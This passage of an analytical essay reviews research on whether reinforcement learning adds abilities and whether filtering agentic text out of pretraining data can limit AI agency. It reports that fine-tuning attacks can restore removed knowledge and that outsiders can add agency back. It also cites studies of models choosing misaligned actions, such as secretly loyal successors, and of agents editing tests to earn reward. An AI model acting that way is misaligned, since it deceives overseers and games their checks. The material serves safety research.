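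Power sampling can also make majority voting less accurate. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports that it lowers the accuracy of a vote by up to 18.5 points because it concentrates the answers on a few lines of reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a model. Some think it mostly makes the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Others think it can add abilities that the base model lacked. If the first view is right, search could recover much of the benefit without further training.

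The usual test is to give a base model and a model trained with reinforcement learning many tries at each problem. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the trained models do better with few tries, but that base models can catch up with many. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a possible reason. Training rewards only the correct answers that the model produces, so the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

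The changes can also be small. Zhang and colleagues had a base model write answers to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. The base model's score rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model start every answer with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. But the other useful tokens came from the trained model, and power sampling had not produced a substitute for them.

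In a broader study from September 2026, Sun and colleagues ran pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning, with many sampling and search methods. On MATH500, they compared Qwen2.5-7B with its trained version under 24 methods. With up to four tries, the base model never caught up. With 16 tries, it matched or beat the trained model under 13 of the methods.

They then looked for a rule that gives the number of tries the base model needs:

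$$N_{\text{base}}\approx c\,N_{\text{RL}}^{\,\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ depends on the type of benchmark, and $c$ also depends on the model. Across four benchmarks, the base model's scores under this rule differed from the trained model's by 3.41 points on average. This supports the sharpening view, but a much simpler prediction, based on the base model always choosing its most probable token, was off by only 3.70 points. The difference between 3.41 and 3.70 is within the margin of error. The scores also count a problem as solved if any try is right, so someone without a verifier couldn't obtain them.

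Other evidence suggests that search cannot fully replace training. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged reinforcement learning solved tasks that the base model failed even with many tries. Sun and colleagues cite this result but did not test such long training themselves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can combine simple skills into long solutions that were absent from the base model. Tuyls and colleagues added a reward for varied answers during training, and their model needed 80 tries on AIME problems to match what standard reinforcement learning achieved with 256.

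In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) attribute the apparent limit to rewarding only correct final answers. They trained a model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised this to 10.2%, and rewarding five intermediate steps as well raised it to 92.2%. This is not clearly a new ability, because at 3.9% per try the original model had an 86% chance of solving the problem at least once in 50 tries. When the researchers first suppressed the correct answer until the model never produced it, rewarding the steps brought back part of the reasoning but not the answer. The step rewards also required someone to know the solution.

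Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a related result for simplified models. Training with rewards for final answers can need a number of checks that grows exponentially with the answer's length to go beyond what the base model already covers. With feedback after every token, the number grows only in proportion to the length. Similarly, opening a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each can take ten billion tries, but a hundred are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit.

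Search methods also differ in when they get feedback. Repeated sampling gets it only on whole answers, while Hao and colleagues' tree search could score every move. Whether a developer can go beyond what a base model can already do may therefore depend more on getting feedback along the way than on the choice between search and training.

### From answers to actions

Most of these tests ask for one short answer that code can check immediately. An agent often has to look something up before it can choose its next step, and repeated attempts cannot replace that lookup. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it must first find out who the director is.

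Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested agents on 100 questions of this kind, using a ReAct loop with a search tool (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026). With 64 tries per question, the original model solved 77 and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained version solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but if the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The original model's developer had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model.

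On a single try, the original model scored slightly higher, 36.3% to 33.5%. A third version, trained to imitate 200 expert demonstrations, solved only 73 questions in 64 tries and used a much narrower range of searches. Training on agentic demonstrations can therefore make searching over a model's outputs less effective, at least when there are few demonstrations.

None of these experiments gave an agent a long task with irreversible actions and no way to check the outcome. Chen and Chen's test with whole games came closest, because Qwen-27B had to rate its own options without a verifier. Its success rate rose by 9 points. But a game lasted at most 40 steps, and the agent could usually recover from a bad move.

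Irreversible actions rule out repeated sampling, because the agent gets only one try. It has to compare its options before acting, which requires a good simulator or good forecasts. Chen and Chen could show their models the true result of every action only because they could replay the game. When the models used their own forecasts instead, their individual choices did not improve. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), which trains agents to look ahead in simulated tasks, cautions that wrong predictions could lead to unsafe actions in robots or in systems that use real tools.

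Without a verifier, a search can still favour text to which the model assigns high probability. Karan and Du tested one such method, power sampling, on 805 general requests, such as writing film reviews, with another language model judging the replies. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 7.1 to 8.6, above the 7.6 it reached with reinforcement learning. However, these were single replies, and Zhang and colleagues found a problem with long outputs. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12% to 22%.

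A probable action may not achieve the goal. Power sampling, like an agent that acts by continuing a text, relies on examples of competent action in the training data, so filtering out those examples would probably make competent actions harder to find.

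## Can demonstrations of agency be filtered out of training data?

Before removing demonstrations of agency, a developer has to decide what counts as one. The definition can range from only the logs of AI agents to most of what people have written.

### What would have to go

Logs of AI agents are the easiest to leave out, because they have a recognisable format and developers usually add them on purpose. But a filter for such logs would miss the human records that developers can turn into similar data. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) builds agent-style training data from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a software project. Its best model, which started from a base model that did not specialise in code, solved 58.5% of the problems in a software engineering test.

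Records of tool use are more widespread. Programming forums and manuals are full of terminal sessions, in which someone types a command and the computer prints the result. Removing these might not stop a model from learning to call tools, because a tool call looks much like ordinary code. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) uses this similarity to explain why a model with 600 million parameters could write new, valid commands. The brackets and labels of a tool call are rare in prose, but code supplies billions of examples of similar syntax. If this explanation is right, a developer who wanted to keep a model from learning to call tools would have to remove much of the code as well.

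Some news stories, research papers and science fiction describe how AIs behave. Many of these descriptions don't record a sequence of actions, but a model trained on them may learn to predict what an AI would do, and so how to continue a text in which the model plays an AI.

Step-by-step human problem solving includes recipes, repair manuals, laboratory protocols, annotated chess games and maths solutions that show false starts. Models probably get much of their information about the effects of actions from text like this. A recipe records a cook's attempt to make a meringue, but it is also evidence that egg whites stiffen when beaten, and a filter that removed the record would remove the evidence too.

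The broadest category is stories and dialogue about people who want things. It includes novels, biographies, most history and news, court judgments, and emails arranging meetings. Removing it would leave mostly reference material, such as dictionaries, star catalogues and descriptions of species.

### Agents wrote the text

Gwern Branwen objects that agents wrote the training text, so a model that learns to predict it is already learning to imitate agents. This applies even to a description of a beetle, which has no characters. Its author wanted readers to be able to identify the beetle, and a model that has picked up on this aim will be better at predicting which feature the author mentions next. Filtering out text about people would therefore still leave the model learning to imitate whoever wrote the rest.

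The computer scientist Boaz Barak instead sees large models as sources of intelligence that are not agents themselves. This view has some appeal, because a model can continue the prosecution's closing speech as readily as the defence's. The model doesn't seem to have its own goal for the verdict, and the goal comes from whoever wrote the prompt.

The two views are compatible, because a model may be able to imitate people with goals without having a goal that lasts from one prompt to the next. Both are discouraging for a developer who hopes to prevent agents by filtering training data. If Branwen is right, no filter can remove everything that teaches a model to imitate agents, and if Barak is right, somebody can still supply a goal to a model that has none of its own.

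Branwen's point applies more strongly to some texts than others, though. Someone describing a beetle pursues one modest aim for a few hundred words, and the text doesn't show anything going wrong. An agent that repairs software may have to take fifty steps, read an error message after many of them and change its plan. A model could learn to write like a naturalist and still be very bad at repairing software. Filtering might therefore make a model a much worse agent even if it can't remove every trace of agency.

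### Four filtering experiments

Researchers have tested filtering on narrower targets. *Deep Ignorance* removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed medical content, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to leave biology intact. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) removed discussion of AI. Each study trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared them.

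| Study | Parameters | Amount removed | Main effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 8.4% of documents in the main training stage | Chance-level score on one of two tests of dangerous biology | None found on general tests |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" size, no figure given | Not given | Score on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where chance is 25% | None significant |
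| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 3% to 50% of tokens in the tests that varied the amount | Near-chance scores on two medical exams | Slightly worse at biology |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 9.3% of the data in the main training stage | Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% | Average score on seven general tests fell from 0.49 to 0.48 |

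The weapons studies removed facts, the medical study removed something closer to a skill, and Tice and colleagues changed a tendency. Agency involves all three, because an agent has to know what its actions will do, be able to plan and recover from mistakes, and be inclined to pursue the goal.

### Removing facts

Filtering works best for removing facts. *Deep Ignorance* used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. Its strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. A milder version, used only in a late stage of training, used a small classifier to identify and keep the harmless documents among those flagged. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training.

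The standard test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest of the four options scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a separate test that scored each answer on its own, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant papers. The models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Good data was more of an obstacle to the attack than computing power. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, but the collection of papers and its accompanying test had cost over $200,000 to create.

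Supplying the facts in the prompt was much easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer after reading the abstract of a particular paper. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well because they could read and use facts they had never learned. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, did prevent this. No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract.

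This weakness matters more for agency than for weapons. Papers on dangerous biology may be hard to find, but anyone can write a few examples of an agent at work and put them in every prompt, as Yao and colleagues did with ReAct.

The effect at Anthropic was smaller. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering reduced this to 5.8. Chen and colleagues also found that the quality of a filter is hard to judge in advance. They tried six classifiers on test documents that language models had written, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of the harmful content, did best. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged in real training data, the resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than the unfiltered one. The small classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents did not resemble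 real ones and that a short description can't capture what makes a document harmful. A description of what makes a document agentic would be even harder to write.

### Removing a skill

Medicine requires both factual knowledge and skill in reasoning from symptoms to causes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes removing individual medical tokens from training data, because medical phrases often appear in documents about something else. A classifier identifies these tokens using the words on both sides, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computing one. The most effective version of the method replaces each medical token with a blank marker and does not train the model to predict it.

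The researchers' largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth as much computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models. To catch up with an ordinary model, the filtered model needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning data as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training.

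Larger models might eventually reverse this trend. The researchers warn that a very capable model could learn a skill from the few examples a filter misses. OpenAI's GPT-2 did something similar on a small scale when it learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

A filter would probably miss many demonstrations of agency. Suppose that a fifth of a 500-billion-token dataset shows people pursuing goals. A filter that removed 99% of this material would leave a billion tokens, over three times as much text as the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used.

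Goal pursuit is also harder to recognise than medical content because it has no vocabulary of its own. "She opened the drawer" doesn't mention a goal, but the woman may be looking for her keys or putting her socks away, and both are goals. Even a small increase in labelling errors made the medical filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the filter to remove anything doubtful, but in the medical case this also made the models worse at predicting other text. A strict enough filter for goal pursuit would remove most of the dataset.

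The text a filter detects can also differ from the text a developer wants to remove. The medical classifier detects tokens about medicine, but the aim is to remove tokens that teach a model to practise it. The filter worked because these overlap heavily. Text about agents and text that teaches planning may not overlap as much. A model might learn to break a problem into parts from computer programs or mathematical proofs, which need not mention anyone with goals.

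### Changing a tendency

A model may be able to do something but unlikely to do it. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on text about AI affects how a model behaves when its prompt identifies it as an AI. Their filter removed general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of other non-human minds, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining text.

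They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. In scenarios based on articles, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. In scenarios based on textbooks, the rates were 40% and 22%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model did not favor misaligned actions, but the filtered model avoided them more often.

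Adding text worked better than removing it. Tice and colleagues added artificial documents about well-behaved AIs to the unfiltered data, where they made up about 1% of the total. Misaligned choices fell to 9% on the article scenarios and to 6% on the textbook scenarios, for which the researchers had written no documents. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model trained on the filtered data has hardly any such examples to follow.

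Post-training changed these tendencies but did not erase them. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AIs was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training if the model has already learned it well.

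*Deep Ignorance* cites similar evidence from two groups that removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data. They found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies than unfiltered ones. The paper suggests that filtering suits precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not tendencies, which a model can exhibit without knowing anything precise.

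*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* describes training models to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused these questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model while still answering ordinary requests, probably because it could refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That doesn't work for toxic messages, which consist mostly of familiar words. Requests to pursue a goal also use familiar words, so a model trained without agentic demonstrations might have trouble learning which requests would turn it into an agent.

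In all of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, the model makes one choice between two written options. Their models were too weak for tool use or scaffolds, so the results show which described action a model chooses, but not what it would do over a long task.

### A model that stops at 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) excluded much more text, though for a different reason. *Introducing talkie* describes a language model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 to study how well a model can generalise beyond its data. The text, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases, contained almost nothing about digital computers and no logs of AI agents. They also trained a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

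Levine and colleagues tested whether models like talkie could learn to program from examples in the prompt. They showed a few Python functions to pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on web data, and gave each model 100 tries at every problem in HumanEval, the set of programming tasks that Karan and Du also used. The web-trained models, which had seen code in training, did far better. The old-text models solved some problems, and they improved slowly but steadily with scale.

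The models' correct answers were all either single lines, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to a program in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which suggests that it understood what it means to reverse an operation.

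So a model can pick up the beginnings of a skill from a prompt, even when its training data predates the skill. But even with 100 tries at each problem and something to copy, the model tested did far worse than one whose training data included the skill.

talkie did better on other abilities, coming close to its twin on tests of basic language understanding and arithmetic. It was further behind on tests of knowledge, but about half of that gap disappeared when the researchers left out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. Some of the rest may come from poor scanning. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on standard machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

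Even a cut-off date is hard to enforce, though it is a much clearer criterion than agency. Old books come with modern introductions, and some files have the wrong date. The researchers ran a classifier to catch such text, but talkie still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Post-training also reintroduced modern influences. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned talkie for conversation on material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then trained it further with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its replies. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but an earlier, smaller version of talkie replied in listicles after this process.

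### talkie as a coding agent

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the Hugging Face user ricdomolm describes turning talkie into an agent by fine-tuning it on 100,000 logs of AI agents working on software problems. Using a simple scaffold, the agent attempted 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified and solved between 16 and 23 of them in each of five runs, an average of 4.5%. The web-trained twin, after the same fine-tuning, averaged 5.75% over three runs. The difference is about six problems, and runs of the same talkie agent differed by as many as seven, so the gap may be due to chance.

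A model pretrained on almost no text about computers became nearly as good a programming assistant as one pretrained on the web. On its face, this suggests that 100,000 demonstrations can make up for the absence of all modern text. If so, they could presumably make up for a filter that removed much less.

But both agents were very weak. They failed at more than nine problems in ten, while the best run on the public leaderboard solved nearly 80% of the full set. Scores this low can't show much about what the models' pretraining contributed. A better base model might have gained far more from the same logs.

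The fine-tuning also consisted of agentic demonstrations, so the experiment shows that someone can add demonstrations back after pretraining, but not that a scaffold can work without them. ricdomolm gives no score for talkie in the same scaffold before fine-tuning, which is the comparison relevant to Tallinn's argument.

Talkie's original data also contained examples of agency. It had no tool calls, but books and newspapers from before 1931 are full of detectives, explorers, generals and people writing to ask for loans. *Frankenstein*, published in 1818, could have taught a model what to expect of an artificial being. The cut-off removed almost all the material in the narrow categories above but left the broad categories in place.

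### An experiment that would test the idea

None of these experiments removed agentic demonstrations in general. Tice and colleagues removed descriptions of AI but left the people, and talkie's developers removed a century of text without regard to whether anyone in it had a goal. A direct test would train several models from scratch on different versions of one dataset:

1. The full dataset.
2. The dataset without logs of AI agents and records of tool use.
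3. The same, but also without step-by-step human problem solving.
4. The same, but also without stories and dialogue about people pursuing goals.

An experiment to test such filtering would have to replace the removed text with other text, so that every model trained on the same amount. Each filtered model would also need a control model trained on data from which an equal amount of text had been removed at random. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a filtered model was a worse agent because it lacked demonstrations of agency or because its data was less varied.

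The most informative addition would be a version of the text that keeps the facts but no longer shows anyone pursuing a goal. A program could rewrite each recipe or repair log as a list of causes and effects, so that the story of the meringue becomes a statement that egg whites stiffen when beaten. If a model trained on the rewritten text planned as well as one trained on the originals, the demonstrations would have mattered only for the information they contained.

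The researchers would then compare the models in four ways. They would ask each model to forecast the results of actions, run it in a loop like ReAct's, and connect it to a planner. Finally, they would fine-tune the filtered model on more and more demonstrations until it caught up with the unfiltered one.

If Tallinn's argument is right, a filtered model would do badly in the loop, which relies on imitation, and well in the planner, which relies on forecasts. If it also did badly in the planner, the forecasting test would help explain why. Poor forecasts would mean the filter had removed knowledge of what actions do, while good forecasts would suggest a fault in the planner, such as a search that missed the best actions.

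The amount of computing required is an obstacle. Tice and colleagues' models each took about 20,000 hours on a top-end graphics processor and were still too weak for realistic agent tasks. A practical version would have to use simple tests, such as the household game ALFWorld or the block-stacking puzzles that Hao and colleagues' base model solved with search.

An even cheaper version of the experiment could generate all its text from a simulated household, using a program that labels whether each character is pursuing a goal. Researchers could train one model on text about characters who fetch mugs, heat them and put them away, and another on text about characters who open cupboards and switch on microwaves at random. They could match the two sets so that each action and its result appeared equally often in both. The second set would contain no demonstrations of agency, and the researchers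 would not need a classifier, which could make errors and let some through. The results would be less informative about models that learn from human writing, where actions and the reasons for them are mixed together.

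## What does filtering achieve if agency can be added afterwards?

If a developer removed enough demonstrations from the training data that the model made good forecasts but was bad at acting as an agent, how much safer the model became would depend on the source of the danger. The model might acquire unintended goals in training, its developer might deliberately build an agent from it, or an outsider might build one using open weights or a paid account with the company that runs the model.

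### Goals that nobody intended

Filtering works best against unintended goals because nobody is trying to undo the filtering. If stories about machines that resist being switched off would teach a model to resist too, removing those stories takes away the examples. Tice and colleagues' filter made misaligned choices rarer, and it seems to have worked roughly this way.

The effect of filtering might last after the model becomes an agent. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) collected 345,667 records of agents at work and found stable patterns of behaviour that come from the underlying model, after allowing for differences in task and scaffold. The paper did not test filtering, but its findings suggest that a model without a particular bad habit won't acquire it just from being run in a loop.

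Filtering the original training data doesn't control what the model learns later. During reinforcement learning, an agent may discover that it can pass a test by editing the test, and the reward will reinforce this even if the model has never read about cheating. Cleaning the later data may not be enough either. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on sequences of tool calls, without written reasoning, to imitate the effect of reinforcement learning on an agent, and concluded that filtering out harmful actions was insufficient.

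### A developer who wants an agent

Filtering can't stop a developer who wants an agent, because the developer controls the filter. Many developers now deliberately add agent records to their training data. The collection in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* includes records from more than ten scaffolds, because records from a single scaffold transfer poorly to others.

Leaving agent logs out of the training data makes the eventual agent worse. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report from the Russian company Yandex, found that training on written reasoning alone did not produce a strong agent. Adding tool use during pretraining improved the results of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), agent performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of agent data, so each doubling of the data improved performance by about the same amount.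 These results suggest that a developer who filters out agent logs can still build an agent later, but it will be weaker.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that developers will keep wanting agents, partly because people slow machines down. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

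$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

If a human reviewer takes up half the time, making the machine 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times as fast. Removing the reviewer as well makes it 200 times as fast. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, the humans at first chose most of the moves. According to Branwen, from about 2007 their mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided who lost.

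Branwen's other argument is that agents learn better. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, first learned to predict human moves, but became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game had reached. A robot arm that moves at random almost never grips anything, so recordings of its movements contain hardly any successes to learn from. An agent controlling the arm can instead try its best guess, see how it fails and try a better one. Branwen adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

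Boaz Barak agrees that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he argues that prediction and action require different kinds of training. A model can take trillions of training steps on stored text, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward at every step. He therefore expects most of a system's intelligence to come from a large predictor. In his example of a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor accounts for 99.9% of the computation, and a small amount of further training and prompting turns it into an agent.

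That percentage describes an older generation of models, and developers now rely more on post-training. But if Barak is even roughly right, filtering offers little protection against a determined developer, because it leaves the predictor in place, and the predictor is the expensive part of an agent.

### Adding agency by reward

A developer can also train an agent without records of others doing tasks, by using reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing them.

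The model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, a batch of 64 attempts contains at least one success 47% of the time. If it succeeds in 0.01% of attempts, only 0.6% of batches contain one. How much a filter hinders this kind of training therefore depends on how far it lowers the initial success rate.

Reinforcement learning alone can greatly improve a model that is already a capable agent. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) describes a coding model made by applying "pure reinforcement learning" to an existing model, Kimi K3. It scored 41.3% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 24.1% for the previous version, which Cognition had trained in the same way. Its score on a test of exploiting security flaws also rose, from 12.1% to 27.3%. But Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 had already been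 through extensive reinforcement learning for agentic coding, so these gains don't show how much reinforcement learning could improve a model trained on filtered data.

Models with weaker starting abilities often need to train on demonstrations before reinforcement learning. In *ImagineAgent* (2026), a model meant to use tools to interpret images used them less and less under direct reinforcement learning, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples before trying again. *MENTOR* (2025) recommends a short warm-up on demonstrations for models that can't yet produce working tool calls. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) tried to train a new language model by alternating next-word prediction with a rewarded summarising game. The reward did not rise in any of four runs, and the model's output became nonsense.

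In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) show how many demonstrations a model may need if it is trained from scratch. They trained very small models on the recorded decisions of larger ones. In a version of the household game ALFWorld where the agent has to ask about missing instructions, a model with about 10 million parameters completed 7.5% of tasks after training on 8,020 decisions and 67.2% after 63,379. Reinforcement learning could then make a small model better than the larger model that taught it. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, the teacher averaged 12 achievements per game and the student eventually reached 14.3 in training. In a simulated shop, the student remained slightly worse than its teacher.

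A filtered predictor would probably fall between Kimi K3 and these tiny models. It would understand language well but have little practice at using tools. Nobody appears to have tried reinforcement learning on one. Its developer could make early successes more likely by starting with easy tasks or rewarding intermediate steps. The developer could also connect the predictor to a planner, save the successful runs and train the predictor on them. Despite the filtering, the predictor would then learn from agentic demonstrations, though ones produced with its own forecasts.

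### An outsider with the weights

An outsider who wants to fine-tune an open-weight model into an agent can easily find records of agents' behavior. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* uses records published by 21 benchmarks. Olmedo (2025) released another 400,000 records in *mini-coder*.

An outsider may need very few training records to add agency to a model. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used only 78, the fewest in any of these experiments. Four doctoral students made them by working through software and research projects with GPT-5. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in total. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5, a model with 355 billion parameters, on these records raised its score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks, from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 records from another collection raised its score only to 47.8%.

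GLM-4.5 improved much less on seven other tests of coding and tool use, where its average rose from 42.1% to 45.6%. As an example of the requests they used, Xiao and colleagues describe a project to build the board game Gomoku in stages, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is almost the same. Part of the large gain may therefore come from practice on similar tasks.

Other experiments also needed only a few hundred records. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), 239 records built from chains of related software changes worked better than much larger datasets. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) made a model about 2.4 times as successful at operating a computer by training it on 312 human demonstrations, to which another AI model had added alternative actions.

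Nobody had filtered agentic demonstrations out of the training data for the models in these experiments, and GLM-4.5's developers had designed it partly for agentic work. The experiments show that a few good examples can bring out or redirect an ability that a model already has, but a model trained on filtered data might have much less agentic ability to bring out.

Training on more data can create more of the ability from scratch. Training on Olmedo's records raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 4.0% to 26.8%. Before this training, the model solved only 25.1% of the problems even with 100 tries at each, so the training improved its score more than repeated sampling could. The model trained on text from before 1931, which ricdomolm fine-tuned on 100,000 records, averaged only 4.5%.

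Building a narrow agent may not require general pretraining. Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, trained models from scratch using only records of coding agents. A model with 905 million parameters solved 34 of 91 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and one with only 22.8 million solved 3. These scores aren't directly comparable with ricdomolm's because the tests used different sets of problems. Still, an outsider with enough records could build a coding agent without using the filtered model.

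Filtering therefore makes it harder for outsiders with the weights to build an agent, but doesn't prevent it. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that the 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning its filtered models withstood is not a large amount in absolute terms, and that a few thousand more steps would cost little. An outsider could reach 300 million tokens with about 7,000 records of the length Xiao and colleagues used, and far more records than that are free to download.

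### An outsider with an account

A customer who pays to send prompts to a model usually can't change its weights as freely, but can still write a scaffold and put demonstrations in the prompt. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) found that choosing demonstrations to suit each task worked much better than always using the same one, and made an agent about 21 percentage points more reliable across repeated runs of the same task. Each additional full demonstration added roughly 100,000 tokens to a run, but short excerpts were also effective and added almost none. With both, an agent without extra training could compete with most trained agents, though the models' training data had again not been filtered.

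The customer could also write something like Tallinn's master program and use the model only for forecasts. Filtering doesn't block this unless it also damages the forecasts. The company that runs the model could interfere more effectively by limiting the number of requests or closing the account. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner compared 8,000 action sequences for every action, and an account that sent thousands of nearly identical forecast requests would be easy to notice. A more efficient planner would need fewer forecasts and be harder to spot.

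### The planning overhang

Better predictors could make the first capable wrapper more dangerous. If predictors keep improving while nobody connects them to goals, the first person to do so successfully will get a strong agent, and people will have had no chance to learn from the failures of weaker ones. This worry is called a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which so much computing power is already available that a new kind of program can use it at full scale immediately.

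A filter that worked as intended could make a later jump in agency larger. It would keep the model's forecasting ability but remove its ability to act, leaving a wider gap that a good wrapper could suddenly close. Help with planning may also be more useful to a machine than to its users. Raising a model's planning from poor to human level gives people little, because they can already plan that well, but it supplies an essential ability to a goal-seeking program that has no planner of its own.

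Some people conclude that developers should build agents sooner, while predictors are still weak. That would help only if the early failures were small and people learned from them. It would also give developers more practice at building agents. Improving predictors more slowly would reduce the overhang too.

For now the overhang is probably small in areas such as programming, where companies build agents from each new model as soon as they can. The overhang would matter more if a developer kept a very strong predictor away from tools and goals for years and then lost control of the weights. Even then, the first wrapper would need a good way to search through plans, and long-range forecasts might still be unreliable.

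### Why filter anyway?

The best argument for filtering is that most people who use a model aren't trying to change it, so reducing its unintended tendencies would be worthwhile even if a skilled outsider could restore them. Filtering is also one of the few safeguards that remain when someone downloads the weights, since a company can't supervise a copy running on another person's computer.

If a model stays on the company's servers, the company could combine filtering with other limits. It could refuse to offer fine-tuning, limit the model to read-only tools, and watch for accounts that run planners. Filtering would reduce the chance that the model itself worked against these limits.

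Developers might also make it harder to turn a predictive model into an agent by doing more than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on data without medical documents. For some models, they also added a step after every 50 ordinary training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, and a model with the extra steps needed 2.09 million. The extra steps hardly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text, but made it somewhat worse at biology.

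Even after a twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is less text than Xiao and colleagues' 78 records contain. Training a model to be bad at predicting goal-directed behaviour could also make it bad at predicting people.

### What a filter could cost

The simplest objection is that filtering would take away what makes the model useful. It might weaken the model's forecasts as well as its ability to act. If Branwen is right that customers want agents, a developer who filters will lose business to one who doesn't, and the filtered model will protect few people because few will use it.

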